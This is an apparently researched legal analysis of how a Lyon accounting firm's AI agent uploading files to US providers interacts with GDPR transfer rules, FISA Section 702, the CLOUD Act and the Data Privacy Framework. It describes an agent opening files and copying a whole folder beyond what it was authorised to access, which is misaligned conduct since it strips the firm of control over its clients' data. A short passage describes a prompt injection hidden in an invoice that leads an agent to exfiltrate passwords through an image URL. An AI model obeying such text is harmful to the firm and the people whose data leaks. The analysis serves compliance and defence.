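According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, the judgment means that whether coded data is personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned. The same comments can therefore be personal data for the SRB and not for Deloitte. But a controller must also tell people who will receive their data, and Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the Court judges this duty from the controller's viewpoint at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the people who commented, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient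 whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation exactly as the GDPR does.

The judgment did not decide whether sending coded data abroad is a transfer when only the exporter can identify anyone. Arguably it is not, because Chapter V protects personal data in the importer's hands and the importer has none. But the EDPB's test is based on what the exporter discloses, and for the exporter the data are still personal. The board's earlier recommendations also treat coding and encryption as ways of protecting a transfer, which would make little sense if using them meant there was no transfer. It is safer for an exporter to assume that Chapter V applies.

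An agent that can open any file in a folder will often undo the coding. Suppose customer 4417 in the coded database bought something for €312.60 on 12 March, and a receipt elsewhere in the folder shows the same amount and date next to a name. Once the agent has opened both files, the provider has enough information to identify the customer. Coding would protect customers better if the agent could open only the coded file.

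Whether encrypted data counts as personal also depends on who receives it. ZCode's archives were meant for storage at Alibaba Cloud, while Z.ai held the key. Any personal data in them would have remained personal for Z.ai, but might not have been personal for Alibaba if it had no realistic way to get the key. A provider that runs a model on the text can read what it receives, so any personal data in the text remains personal for that provider too.

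### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have added a recipient-based test to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if somebody else could. The EDPB and the EDPS objected in a joint opinion. White quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

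Member states had opposed the new definition since February 2026, and the position announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) omits it. The treatment of coded data could still change, however, because the Council's text would add wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person counts as identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

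Progress in the European Parliament has been slow. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments to the parts on the GDPR and online tracking. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament paused its negotiations after disputes inside its largest political group, the centre-right EPP. Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing definition applies, as the Court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*.

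Other parts of the package could affect agents more directly. The Council's text contains an exception, with added safeguards, for processing sensitive data in the development and operation of AI systems, which might apply to the sick notes. It also contains a provision on personal data used "in the context of AI", which noyb's *AI* describes as an automatic presumption in favour of AI companies' interests. That is an opponent's reading, and the wording may change. Both provisions concern whether an organisation may process the data at all, so they would not change the EDPB's criteria for a transfer.

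### Transfer, breach and over-collection

A single upload can break several rules at once, and the remedies differ. Collecting more personal data than necessary violates the data minimisation principle. A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other things, and it can happen without the data leaving France. A transfer to a third country, by contrast, may be lawful.

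| What happens in Lyon | Over-collection | Transfer | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens an irrelevant sick note, using a model on the firm's own server | Yes | No | Probably not |
| The agent sends the 40 invoices to its provider in the United States | No | Yes | No |
| The agent emails an invoice to the wrong client, in Lille | No | No | Yes |
| The software copies all 6,200 files to the United States without the firm's knowledge | Yes | Probably | Probably |

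It is uncertain whether the last row describes a breach, because the software worked as its maker intended and nobody broke in. But the firm had authorised access only for matching invoices, and disclosing the whole folder went beyond that. The harm may be smaller because the files went to a company the firm already uses, but the disclosure was still unauthorised.

The case is clearer when an attacker steals the data. The AEPD describes attacks in which someone hides instructions in a document, such as an invoice containing text that people cannot see. An agent that reads the invoice might collect passwords or payroll data and send them to the attacker inside a web address, disguised as a request to load an image. This is a breach wherever the attacker's server is. Calling it a transfer as well would stretch the EDPB's criteria, because the firm did not choose to make the data available.

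A transfer needs a legal route before the data leave. The remedy for over-collection is to narrow access and delete what the provider should never have received. The controller must notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A firm that used Grok Build in June 2026 might have learned of the uploads only from cereblab's analysis in July, and would then have had to find out quickly whether its own files were among them.

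## US intelligence surveillance of data held by American providers

An American company runs the model behind the Lyon firm's agent, and US authorities can order that company to hand over customers' files. This is one of the EDPB's reasons for treating uploads to American providers as transfers. Police and prosecutors use such orders to investigate crimes, while intelligence agencies use them to learn about foreign countries and threats. The agencies rely mainly on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which since 2008 has let them collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person.

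Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but the agencies are still collecting under it and can probably continue until March 2027.

### How Section 702 works

The fullest official account is ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The process has five steps:

1. **Certification.** Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify which kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies may collect. So far there have been four: foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade.
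2. **Court approval.** The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of 11 federal judges, reviews the certifications and the agencies' rules for choosing targets, handling data and searching them. It approves the programme for up to a year. No judge approves the individual targets.
3. **Directives.** The government orders providers to assist. A provider can challenge a directive before the same court, but one that doesn't comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).
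4. **Selectors.** An analyst chooses a target and "tasks" a selector that the target uses, such as an email address or phone number. The agency must explain in writing why it believes the user is a non-American abroad and why the collection is likely to produce foreign intelligence.
5. **Searches.** The collected data go into the agencies' databases, where analysts can later search them by name, phone number or other terms. A search must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence.

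The court sometimes refuses to approve a certification. In February 2025, it rejected the first version of the drug certification because the rules of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA left out a stricter standard that FISA sets for information about Americans. The agencies added the standard, and the court approved the certification in April.

The definition of "foreign intelligence" protects Americans more than everyone else. It includes information about a foreign country that bears on US foreign affairs. Information concerning an American must be necessary to that purpose, while information concerning a French citizen, for example, only has to relate to it. The agencies also don't have to suspect a target of wrongdoing. They need only expect the person to possess, receive or communicate foreign intelligence, so an accountant could meet that test by keeping the books of a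 client who interests the agencies.

### Whether an AI company is a covered provider

Directives can go only to an "electronic communication service provider". The name suggests phone and email companies, but the definition in the U.S. Code's *§ 1881. Definitions* is much wider. It covers:

- telecommunications carriers;
- providers of electronic communication services, such as email;
- providers of remote computing services;
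- other communication service providers with access to communications in transit or in storage;
- since April 2024, any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications;
- the officers, employees, custodians and agents of all of these ("agent" here means a person or company acting for the provider).

An AI company fits most easily under remote computing, which *18 U.S.C. § 2711* defines as offering the public "computer storage or processing services by means of an electronic communications system". A company that receives a customer's invoices over the internet and runs a model on them is selling a processing service under this definition.

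Lawyers on a panel summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie agreed that many AI chatbots are probably both remote computing services and electronic communication services. Both definitions come from the Stored Communications Act, an almost forty-year-old law that governs access to stored data in criminal cases (Pervaiz, 2026). At least one federal investigator has applied that law to OpenAI, in an affidavit that seemed to treat ChatGPT prompts and responses as the contents of stored electronic communications (Stanford CIS, 2026). The investigator cited the rules for both kinds of service without saying which applied. The distinction doesn't matter for Section 702, which covers providers of either kind.

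No published ruling appears to confirm that Section 702 covers AI companies, but exporters would be unwise to count on an exemption. The law's definition of a covered provider was already very broad before 2024. In testimony published by the law firm Alston & Bird, the privacy scholar Peter Swire argued that it covered almost any company operating in both the EU and the United States.

The 2024 change therefore matters less for the AI company than for the businesses that house or service its equipment. A firm that rents out data-centre space or repairs servers may have access to the equipment without offering any communication service. Congress excluded hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants, because otherwise a café with a Wi-Fi router might have been covered. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a civil-liberties institute, told CyberScoop that it is hard to know whether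 fears about the 2024 law have come true because so much of the programme is secret.

### The lapse of June 2026

Congress has always given Section 702 an end date. The 2024 renewal lasted two years, and short extensions followed. The latest, *S. 4465* (2026), moved the end date from 30 April to 12 June. Congress seemed close to a three-year renewal until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats then refused to renew the law, as Michigan Public reports.

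The lapse did not stop the collection. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the transition rules, any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued remains in force until it expires. The court approved another year of surveillance in March, according to three people familiar with the process quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026). The end date usually given is 17 March 2027, as in Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

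The government hasn't published the court's order, so outsiders can't check that date against it. The legal deadline for declassifying the court's opinion passed in September, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). European exporters who want to know the current rules therefore have to rely on the published procedures from 2025.

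A provider might argue that it no longer has to obey a directive based on a repealed law. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) notes that nobody has yet tested the transition rules in court. But in a close precedent, after an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the court decided that it could still enforce directives issued before the expiry, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Brennan Center, which wants the law reformed, also reads the transition rules as allowing collection until March. People on both sides of the debate expect a provider's challenge to fail.

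Supporters want to renew Section 702 before January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers meets. Republican Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes (The American Prospect's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026)). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants a vote this year because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden opposes renewal without major reforms. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026) reports that advocacy groups have asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. The matter was unresolved on 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December by the community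 site anoni.net, still describes it as unresolved.

Most of this debate is about Americans. Agencies collect messages that Americans send to foreign targets, and reformers want a warrant to be required before anyone searches for those messages. That rule would not protect the Lyon firm's customers, because an analyst could still search for their names without a warrant.

### Individual orders under Title I

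If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to use Title I of FISA once the current authorisations expire. Title I dates from 1978 and requires a separate application for each target. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target uses the account or line to be monitored. It must also describe the information it seeks, the types of communications involved and how long the surveillance will last.

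Title I of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) requires probable cause that a foreign power or its agent is using each of the places to be monitored. This is much harder to show than what Section 702 requires, which is that the target is expected to possess useful information. In January 2025, according to ODNI, the court turned down an application because the government had not shown such probable cause. Title I and the similar provisions that require probable cause had about 606 targets in 2025, of whom 557 were not Americans. Section 702 had 349,823, or about 577 times as many. The agencies could move only a small fraction of those targets to Title I without a vast increase in applications.

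If Section 702 ended, US intelligence agencies might turn to other powers. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to identify the targets it stood to lose, find other ways to collect intelligence on them and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Losing Section 702 would remove the agencies' easiest way to get a European's files from an American provider, but it wouldn't end US surveillance of Europeans.

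### Bulk collection and the executive orders

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs intelligence collection outside FISA, most of which takes place abroad. It allows bulk collection, which means gathering large amounts of data without selectors, for example by recording everything that passes through a cable. Section 702 does not permit this, because an analyst has to choose each target, but a targeted programme can still be very large.

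Executive Order 12333 does not give the agencies power to compel a company's help. If the NSA recorded the Lyon firm's traffic as it crossed the Atlantic, it would capture an encrypted upload. It could probably see which AI company the office had contacted and how much data it had sent, but it would have to break the encryption to read the invoices. The provider has already decrypted them, so an order to the provider is the more direct way to get the contents.

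President Biden's Executive Order 14086, signed in October 2022, restricts both kinds of collection. An agency may collect signals intelligence, which includes intercepted communications, only if necessary to advance an approved intelligence priority. The collection must also be proportionate, meaning the agency must weigh the priority against the effect on people's privacy, whatever their nationality. The order lists 12 permitted objectives, including countering terrorism and understanding the intentions of foreign governments. Agencies may collect in bulk only when targeted collection won't work, and only for six objectives.

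The order also bans collection for certain purposes, such as suppressing dissent or giving American companies a commercial advantage. An agency could not lawfully take the merger papers from the Lyon folder to help an American company outbid the client, but it could collect commercial information for national security reasons. People in certain countries, including EU members, can complain through a redress mechanism that is central to the court case over the Data Privacy Framework.

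ODNI cites a September 2025 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, which found that the agencies had brought their policies and procedures into line with the order. This is useful evidence about written rules and training, but it doesn't establish that analysts' decisions are proportionate in practice.

An executive order is a president's instruction to the agencies, and a later president can amend or revoke it without asking Congress. Order 14086 also allows the president to add objectives, and to keep the additions secret if publishing them would endanger national security. The order was still in force when ODNI described it in April 2026, but a firm that relies on its limits for a five-year contract risks a president changing them before the contract ends.

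### What the statistics show

The number of Section 702 targets has risen every year since ODNI began reporting it, except in 2020:

| Year | Estimated Section 702 targets | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 268,590 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 291,824 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 349,823 | 7,413 |

(The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November.)

The target count may overstate the number of people because ODNI counts each selector as a separate target until it can link several to the same user. The count may also be too low, because a company or other group can count as one target. It excludes people who only exchanged messages with a target, although the agencies collect those messages too.

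The intelligence agencies emphasise that Section 702 surveillance is useful and restrained. According to the government, more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, reports that FBI searches for Americans fell by 94 per cent between 2022 and 2025, from 119,383 to 7,413. The FBI receives data on only about 3 per cent of targets, those relevant to its full national security investigations.

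Civil-liberties groups see the fall in searches as a recovery from earlier abuses, including hundreds of thousands of improper searches, and point out that the FBI still needs no warrant. The number of FBI searches rose by 34 per cent in 2025, although ODNI says it "increased slightly", and the number of targets rose by 20 per cent.

The number of targets, which is growing, matters far more to a customer in Lyon than the number of searches for Americans. The share of the president's briefing that draws on the programme indicates how much the agencies value it, which suggests that they will try hard to keep it, but does not show how many uninvolved people are in the databases.

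AI companies also publish figures, but the law lets them report national security demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives 0 to 249 demands affecting 0 to 249 accounts for the second half of 2025. Anthropic publishes this figure with a one-year delay, and its *Government Requests Report* gives 0 to 99 demands affecting 0 to 99 accounts for all of 2024. Both ranges include national security letters, which can obtain only limited information about a user's identity.

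Since the ranges start at zero, either company may have received no FISA demands at all. At most a few hundred accounts were affected, so the two companies supplied at most a tiny part of a programme with about 350,000 targets. That may change as people move more of their files to AI services, and the 2024 figures are weak evidence about agents that became popular later.

### The 20,000 names

Suppose the agent uploads the Lyon firm's customer database, and one of the 20,000 customers is already a Section 702 target. Agencies may not collect the upload on that basis, because the law forbids them from intentionally collecting communications that mention a target but are not to or from one. The upload goes from the firm to its AI provider and only mentions the customer. An analyst can't use Section 702 to order the provider to hand over every file that contains a certain name.

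The customers' data are at risk if the firm itself becomes a target, which the law allows because the firm is a non-American entity abroad. One of its clients might sell machine tools to a country under US sanctions, and an analyst might expect the firm to have the sales records. The analyst could then task the email address that the accountant uses for the AI account, and the provider might have to hand over the prompts and files it holds for that account. If those files include the customer database, the agency gets 20,000 names unrelated to the machine tools. It could later search for any of those names if the search was reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence.

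About 8 billion people live outside the United States, and there is roughly one Section 702 target for every 23,000 of them. If the firm were as likely to be a target as the average foreigner, there would be a 1 in 23,000 chance that the agencies would collect all 20,000 customer records. Otherwise they would collect none. The expected number of customers affected would be about 0.9 (20,000 divided by 23,000), but that average is misleading because the outcome is all or nothing.

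The real probability could be very different. Most small accounting firms are probably of no interest to the NSA, but one with clients in defence or shipping might be. The analyst would also have to task the right account while the provider still held the file. The provider might keep it for as little as 30 days after an ordinary request, but could keep a background copy for much longer.

For an ordinary customer, the upload makes surveillance possible by a new route but not much more likely. If the database had stayed on a computer in Lyon, a directive to an American provider could not have reached it. Sending only the 40 invoices would also limit the damage, since the agency would get only the names on those invoices. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* advises people with sensitive data to use end-to-end encryption, because a provider can't hand over text that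 it can't decrypt. That works for backups and messages, but not for invoices that the provider's model has to read.

If Section 702 ends in March 2027, the same analyst would need a Title I order. To get one, the government would have to persuade a judge that the accounting firm was probably an agent of a foreign power, and a client's sales of machine tools would hardly be enough evidence.

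## US warrants and court orders for personal and company files

If the Lyon firm's client had broken US sanctions by selling machine tools, American prosecutors might want the sales records too, and they would not need the intelligence laws to get them. Criminal investigators use the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which specifies what they must show before a provider has to hand over a customer's data. The Act covers both personal data and company secrets, so investigators could use it to seek the payroll and the merger papers in the Lyon folder.

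### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

Investigators have three instruments, and the more revealing the data, the more they have to show:

- A subpoena is a written demand that usually needs no judge's approval beforehand. It yields basic account details, such as the subscriber's name and the times when the user connected.
- A court order requires "specific and articulable facts" showing that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation. It yields further records that are not content, such as whom the user corresponded with.
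- A search warrant requires probable cause to believe that the data contain evidence of a crime. It yields content, which for an AI service means prompts, files and answers.

The statute is less strict than this. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires a warrant for messages that an electronic communication service has stored for 180 days or less. An AI provider fits most easily into a different category, remote computing services, which has other rules. Under an older print of the law at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, investigators can get content from such a service with a warrant, or with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer first. This applies to cloud documents of any age, according to a 2013 Senate report republished by the Federation of American Scientists.

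On that reading, a prosecutor could get the Lyon invoices without showing probable cause. Practice has been stricter since 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails. OpenAI (2026) gives content to US investigators only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent", except in emergencies, and Microsoft has a similar policy. But the Constitution's protection against searches mostly does not cover foreigners abroad, so a French firm may depend on its provider continuing to insist on a warrant.

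The firm may not learn of the warrant. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a court can forbid the provider from telling anyone about it for as long as the court thinks appropriate. OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data unless the law prohibits notice, in which case it promises to notify them once the prohibition expires.

Investigators can also ask a provider to preserve an account's data while they apply for a warrant. OpenAI's US company preserves the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if investigators ask again. If the agent sends a payroll file on 10 March and the provider would normally delete it after 30 days, a preservation request made on 8 April and renewed once could keep the file available until early October.

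### Data in Europe under the CLOUD Act

Before 2018, it was unclear whether a US warrant covered data stored abroad. Microsoft had refused to hand over emails from its servers in Ireland, and the dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress passed the CLOUD Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, a provider must now disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. This made the case moot, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains.

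The CLOUD Act matters to a customer who has chosen storage in Frankfurt. It makes no difference to the ordinary upload from Lyon, which goes to a server in Virginia, because a warrant could always reach files stored there.

To get files stored in Frankfurt, US prosecutors need a company that is within the court's jurisdiction and controls the data. According to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, "minimum contacts" with the United States are enough for jurisdiction. An American parent company has such contacts, and a European company with American customers may too.

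Control is harder to determine because the Act does not define it, as *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out. In other disputes, US courts have asked whether a company has the legal right to obtain the documents, or sometimes just the practical ability. An American parent whose engineers can log into the Frankfurt server would find it hard to deny control. A US court may therefore obtain a Dublin subsidiary's files through its American parent, even if the subsidiary itself does no business in the US.

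OpenAI serves customers in the EEA through an Irish company and asks agencies outside Ireland to send that company requests through government channels, although it may answer some foreign requests directly. This policy does not bind American judges. If OpenAI's US company controls the same data, prosecutors can direct a warrant to that company instead.

A provider can ask the court to narrow or cancel a warrant, for example because it is too vague. It can also invoke comity, the principle that a court should take another country's laws and interests into account. The CLOUD Act created a comity motion, but only for conflicts with the law of a country that has a data access agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have signed one. In a conflict with the law of France, which has no such agreement, the provider has to rely on older case law, which leaves the judge a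 lot of discretion.

An agreement with the EU seems distant. Formal talks began in September 2019 (Wahl, *E-Evidence*, 2019), and the European Commission announced in March 2023 that they were resuming. Events in 2026 then froze them, according to DFRLab's policy paper *Sovereignty without borders* (2026). An agreement would mainly let European investigators send requests directly to American providers. It would also make the special comity motion available in conflicts with European law, but US courts could still issue warrants for data that American companies control.

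### Testimony in the French parliament

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate committee on public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's explicit consent. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not, even for data in European data centres. According to ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act*, the company's representatives said, "If we are compelled, we provide the data". Carniaux added that no European company had been affected in recent years.

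In May 2026, a committee of the French National Assembly questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business AWS under oath. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, pressed them on whether they would have to hand over French data once a US judge had rejected all their objections (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, replied that Microsoft contests such demands in court and had had one case involving a private company in three years. Arnaud David of AWS called the question hypothetical, saying AWS had not given the US government any data belonging to customers outside the United States. Only Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes said that his company cooperates with judges, including American ones. Chatelain took the others' failure to answer as a yes.

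David said AWS's count included secret requests. The committee's chair, Philippe Latombe, doubted that a company could publish an exact number if some requests were secret.

### How often US investigators get European business data

Microsoft publishes the most useful figures. It reports how many business customers outside the United States had content that it stored abroad and gave to US law enforcement.

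| Source and period | Requests about business customers, worldwide | Non-US customers whose content, stored abroad, went to US law enforcement | Of these, in the EU or EFTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January–June 2024 | 166 | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft, July–December 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 |
| Microsoft, January–June 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 |
| Microsoft, July–December 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 |

(EFTA consists of Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland.)

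That makes 14 customers in two years, two of them in Europe. The first European one was a US government contractor. De Bilbao's "one case" does not match these figures, unless she meant only French customers or the same company appears twice. Carniaux's statement is also hard to reconcile with the table, although the disclosure in early 2025 may have come after he testified.

The Lyon firm would probably not appear in such a table. Microsoft generally counts an organisation as a business customer if it buys more than 50 user licences or a subscription to its cloud platform Azure, and the firm has 12 people. The last two columns also leave out content stored in the United States, where the Lyon agent's uploads go.

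Private users' data are a more common target than companies' data. In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 115 US warrants for consumer content stored abroad. Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* puts cross-border disclosures of business content at 0.008 per cent of all law enforcement demands. But more than 99 per cent of those demands concern consumer accounts, so the percentage is a poor measure of the risk to a business.

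AI companies get fewer requests, but the number is growing fast. OpenAI received 13 requests for content in the second half of 2024. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 and disclosed data from 84 accounts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 146 requests for the first half of 2026. Anthropic received two in the second half of 2025, covering eight accounts, and seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts. These totals do not show how many of the users were European businesses.

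### The order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

US courts have generally read the Stored Communications Act as barring a provider from giving a customer's content to a private litigant who has only a civil subpoena. However, a provider that is itself being sued has to preserve its own records as evidence, and those can include customers' files.

In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. MLex's *US judge declines OpenAI's request to lift chat preservation order* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June.

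The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It also covered software that used OpenAI's models through the company's API, unless the customer had a zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and the version for universities were exempt. A 12-person firm with a Team subscription would therefore have been covered, even though its invoices had nothing to do with the case.

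The parties negotiated an end to the order. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the duty to keep new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep most of the logs it had already set aside, but not those of requests from the EEA, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. As an exception, OpenAI agreed to go on preserving logs, regardless of location, from accounts associated with a list of website domains that the publishers had identified, including several French and Spanish sites.

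OpenAI had always promised Team customers that it would remove deleted conversations within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them". That exception took effect because of a lawsuit that did not involve the European customers. If the Lyon firm had deleted a conversation containing a payroll file in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to keep the logs until late September instead of removing them in July.

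OpenAI limited access to the preserved logs to a small legal and security team and said it would use them only to meet legal obligations. Complying with a search warrant is also a legal obligation, so that restriction might not have stopped prosecutors from getting the logs. Customers with zero retention were better protected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

### Article 48 of the GDPR

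Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Governments that sign such a treaty agree to collect evidence for each other. The EU and the United States have had one since 2010.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) sets out what a company in the EU should do when it receives such an order. The order alone does not justify disclosure, which also needs a legal basis under Article 6 (the GDPR's list of grounds for processing) and a transfer route under Chapter V. A processor must also inform the controller without undue delay and follow its instructions, unless European law forbids this. If a treaty provides for cooperation only between governments, the company should generally refer the foreign authority to the national authority.

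A company that wants to answer a US warrant or court order directly will struggle to find a legal basis for doing so. The EDPB accepts legitimate interests as a basis only in exceptional circumstances. In an earlier opinion on the CLOUD Act, it found that people's rights would override a company's interest in avoiding foreign penalties.

The guidelines cover only orders addressed to companies in the EU. If prosecutors serve the American parent and the parent asks its Irish subsidiary for the files, Article 48 does not apply. The subsidiary still needs a legal basis for sending them and a transfer route, which could be an adequacy decision.

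But if the American company already has the files on its own servers, as it does after the Lyon upload, no company in Europe has to hand anything over, so nobody there has a chance to refuse under Article 48. The provider may be liable under the GDPR for disclosing the payroll against the firm's instructions, but by then the prosecutors will already have the file.

### Company secrets and the Data Act

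The price in the merger papers is not personal data, so the GDPR does not protect it. The closest equivalent for non-personal data is Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025. It requires providers of "data processing services" to take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures against foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law.

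As under Article 48, a foreign order is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement. Without one, a provider facing such a conflict may comply only if the foreign legal system meets these conditions:

- It requires the order to be specific and to give reasons, including why it is proportionate.
- A court there can review the provider's objections.
- That court can take into account the interests that European law protects.

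If a request meets the conditions in Article 32, the provider may hand over only the minimum data and must tell the customer first, unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement. A US warrant would arguably meet those conditions, because it rests on probable cause and the provider can raise comity in court. Article 32 may therefore narrow or delay a disclosure without preventing it.

A French statute of 1968, often called the blocking statute, is one national law that could conflict with a US order. It forbids people to supply commercial or financial documents as evidence for foreign proceedings outside treaty channels. It has not deterred American courts much. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held, in a case involving the French company Aérospatiale, that the statute did not stop a US court from ordering a party to produce evidence.

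An AI agent service may count as a data processing service, which the Data Act defines as one that gives customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of configurable, scalable computing resources, but this is uncertain. The Act's preamble lists software delivered online as one kind of data processing service, and a hosted model runs on this sort of shared pool. A provider could still object that its customers buy answers and have no say over the computers that produce them. The case for including an agent service is strongest when the provider also gives the agent a virtual machine to work on, as Anthropic does in the browser version of Claude Code. Agent software that a user installs on an office computer is not a data processing service by itself, though the hosted model it calls may be.

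For the Lyon firm, the definition matters less than where the data is held. Article 32 protects only non-personal data held in the EU, so it does not cover the copy of the merger papers that the agent sent to Virginia.

### A warrant for the merger papers and the payroll

Suppose the client in Lyon plans to merge with a company listed in New York, and somebody buys that company's shares just before the announcement. Prosecutors suspect insider trading and obtain a warrant for everything in the accountant's AI account from March. The agent opened the merger papers and a payroll file that month, and the provider still has both.

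Merger papers may contain both the managers' salaries and the price of the deal, and different European rules apply to each. Which rules apply also depends on where the provider keeps the files and which company receives the warrant.

| Where the files are and who gets the warrant | Payroll and managers' salaries | Merger price |
|---|---|---|
| In Virginia; the American provider | Article 48 does not apply, but disclosure may breach the firm's instructions | Article 32 does not apply, so protection depends on contract and secrecy law |
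| In Frankfurt; the American parent | Article 48 does not apply, but the subsidiary needs a legal basis and a transfer route | Article 32, if the service is a data processing service |
| In Frankfurt; the Irish subsidiary | Article 48; the subsidiary should refer the prosecutors to the treaty | Article 32, if the service is a data processing service |

The provider's best first step is to ask the prosecutors to get the papers from the firm. Microsoft says it always attempts this for business customers, and Anthropic encourages agencies to request data from the customer. Redirecting the request also changes which law applies. Because the firm is in Lyon, Article 48 covers an order addressed to it, and the firm can refer the prosecutors to the treaty. French authorities would then handle the request, including the part about the merger price. Prosecutors who suspect the accountant are likely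 to refuse, because asking the firm would alert the suspect.

The provider can then ask the judge to narrow the warrant. It has a good argument for leaving out the payroll, which has no obvious connection with insider trading. That argument is weaker for the merger papers, which may be the evidence the prosecutors need. The provider could still cite the French statute and the treaty as reasons to use government channels, but the judge may decide that the American investigation matters more.

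If the judge upholds the warrant, the provider has to disclose the files or risk penalties for contempt of court. Disclosure may expose the provider to a fine under the GDPR or a claim from the Lyon firm. An American company will probably obey the American court, which can act against it immediately. If the court has also ordered secrecy, the Lyon firm cannot object or warn its client, because it does not know about the warrant.

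## The EU–US Data Privacy Framework and the challenges to it

The Lyon firm's uploads can be lawful under Chapter V despite the powers of US authorities, but the firm needs a transfer route. The simplest route to the United States is the Data Privacy Framework (DPF), an adequacy decision that the European Commission adopted in July 2023. The DPF covers only American companies that certify to a set of privacy principles. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part by November 2026, according to Duball's *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

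The Data Privacy Framework rests on the Commission's third adequacy decision for the United States. The Court of Justice annulled the first two and is now considering a challenge to the third.

### What certification does

Companies certify themselves under the DPF by publicly promising to follow its principles, and they renew the certification every year. Under the European Commission's decision, exporters may then send them personal data without further authorisation. Exporters don't need standard contractual clauses (SCCs), the contract terms that are the usual alternative. They also don't need a transfer impact assessment (TIA), a documented check of whether the destination's law and practice defeat the safeguards, because the Commission has already assessed US law and found the protection adequate.

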